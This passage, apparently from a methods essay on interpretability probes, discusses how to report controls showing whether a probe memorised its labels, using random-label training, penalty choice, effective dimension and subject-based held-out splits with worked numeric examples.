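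Capacity arguments also need care. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) describes a probe with 53,781 parameters trained on 357 examples, and argues from Cover's theorem that its output layer, with ten inputs, can fit every labelling of at most 11 points. That number is the layer's VC dimension, not its typical capacity. More importantly, the argument ignores the first layer, which holds nearly all the parameters and adapts to the labels. A test that left out one question at a time provides better evidence. The probe got 29 of 48 held-out questions right, whereas guessing at its overall rate of positive answers would have got about 18 right.

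### What a sound control reports

To let readers work out whether a probe could have memorised its training set, a report should give the number of independent labels, n, and the effective dimension of the activations at the penalty used, not just the raw width of the layer.

Regularisation matters just as much, and the control should use the penalty chosen for the real probe. When every example has its own random label, tuning the penalty separately is pointless because every value gives chance accuracy on validation data, so the selection would be random.

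Even a strong penalty may not prevent memorisation. With 1,000 activations from a Gaussian cloud that is equally wide in all 4,096 directions, the probe still fits about 98% of random training labels in the limit of an infinite ridge penalty, because its error rate is Q(√(4,096/1,000)), or about 2%. If the cloud is equally wide in 50 directions and almost flat in the rest, the probe fits only about 59% of the labels under the same penalty, but with a negligible penalty it can use the flat directions to fit all 1,000. The effective dimension alone would not reveal the memorisation in the first case, because it goes to zero as the penalty grows, even though the signs of the scores can remain correct.

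The direct measurement is therefore to train the same probe on random labels and report its training accuracy alongside its training accuracy on the real labels. Held-out accuracy should also be reported for both, using a test set that excludes anything the probe might recognise. Gao and colleagues did this for a dataset of factual statements by keeping all statements about one subject on the same side of the split. Average accuracy at the best layer was 85.8%, compared with 84.3% for a random split, so recognising subjects had not inflated the score. But their probe's 1.9-point lead over a more complex method disappeared when they split by subject.
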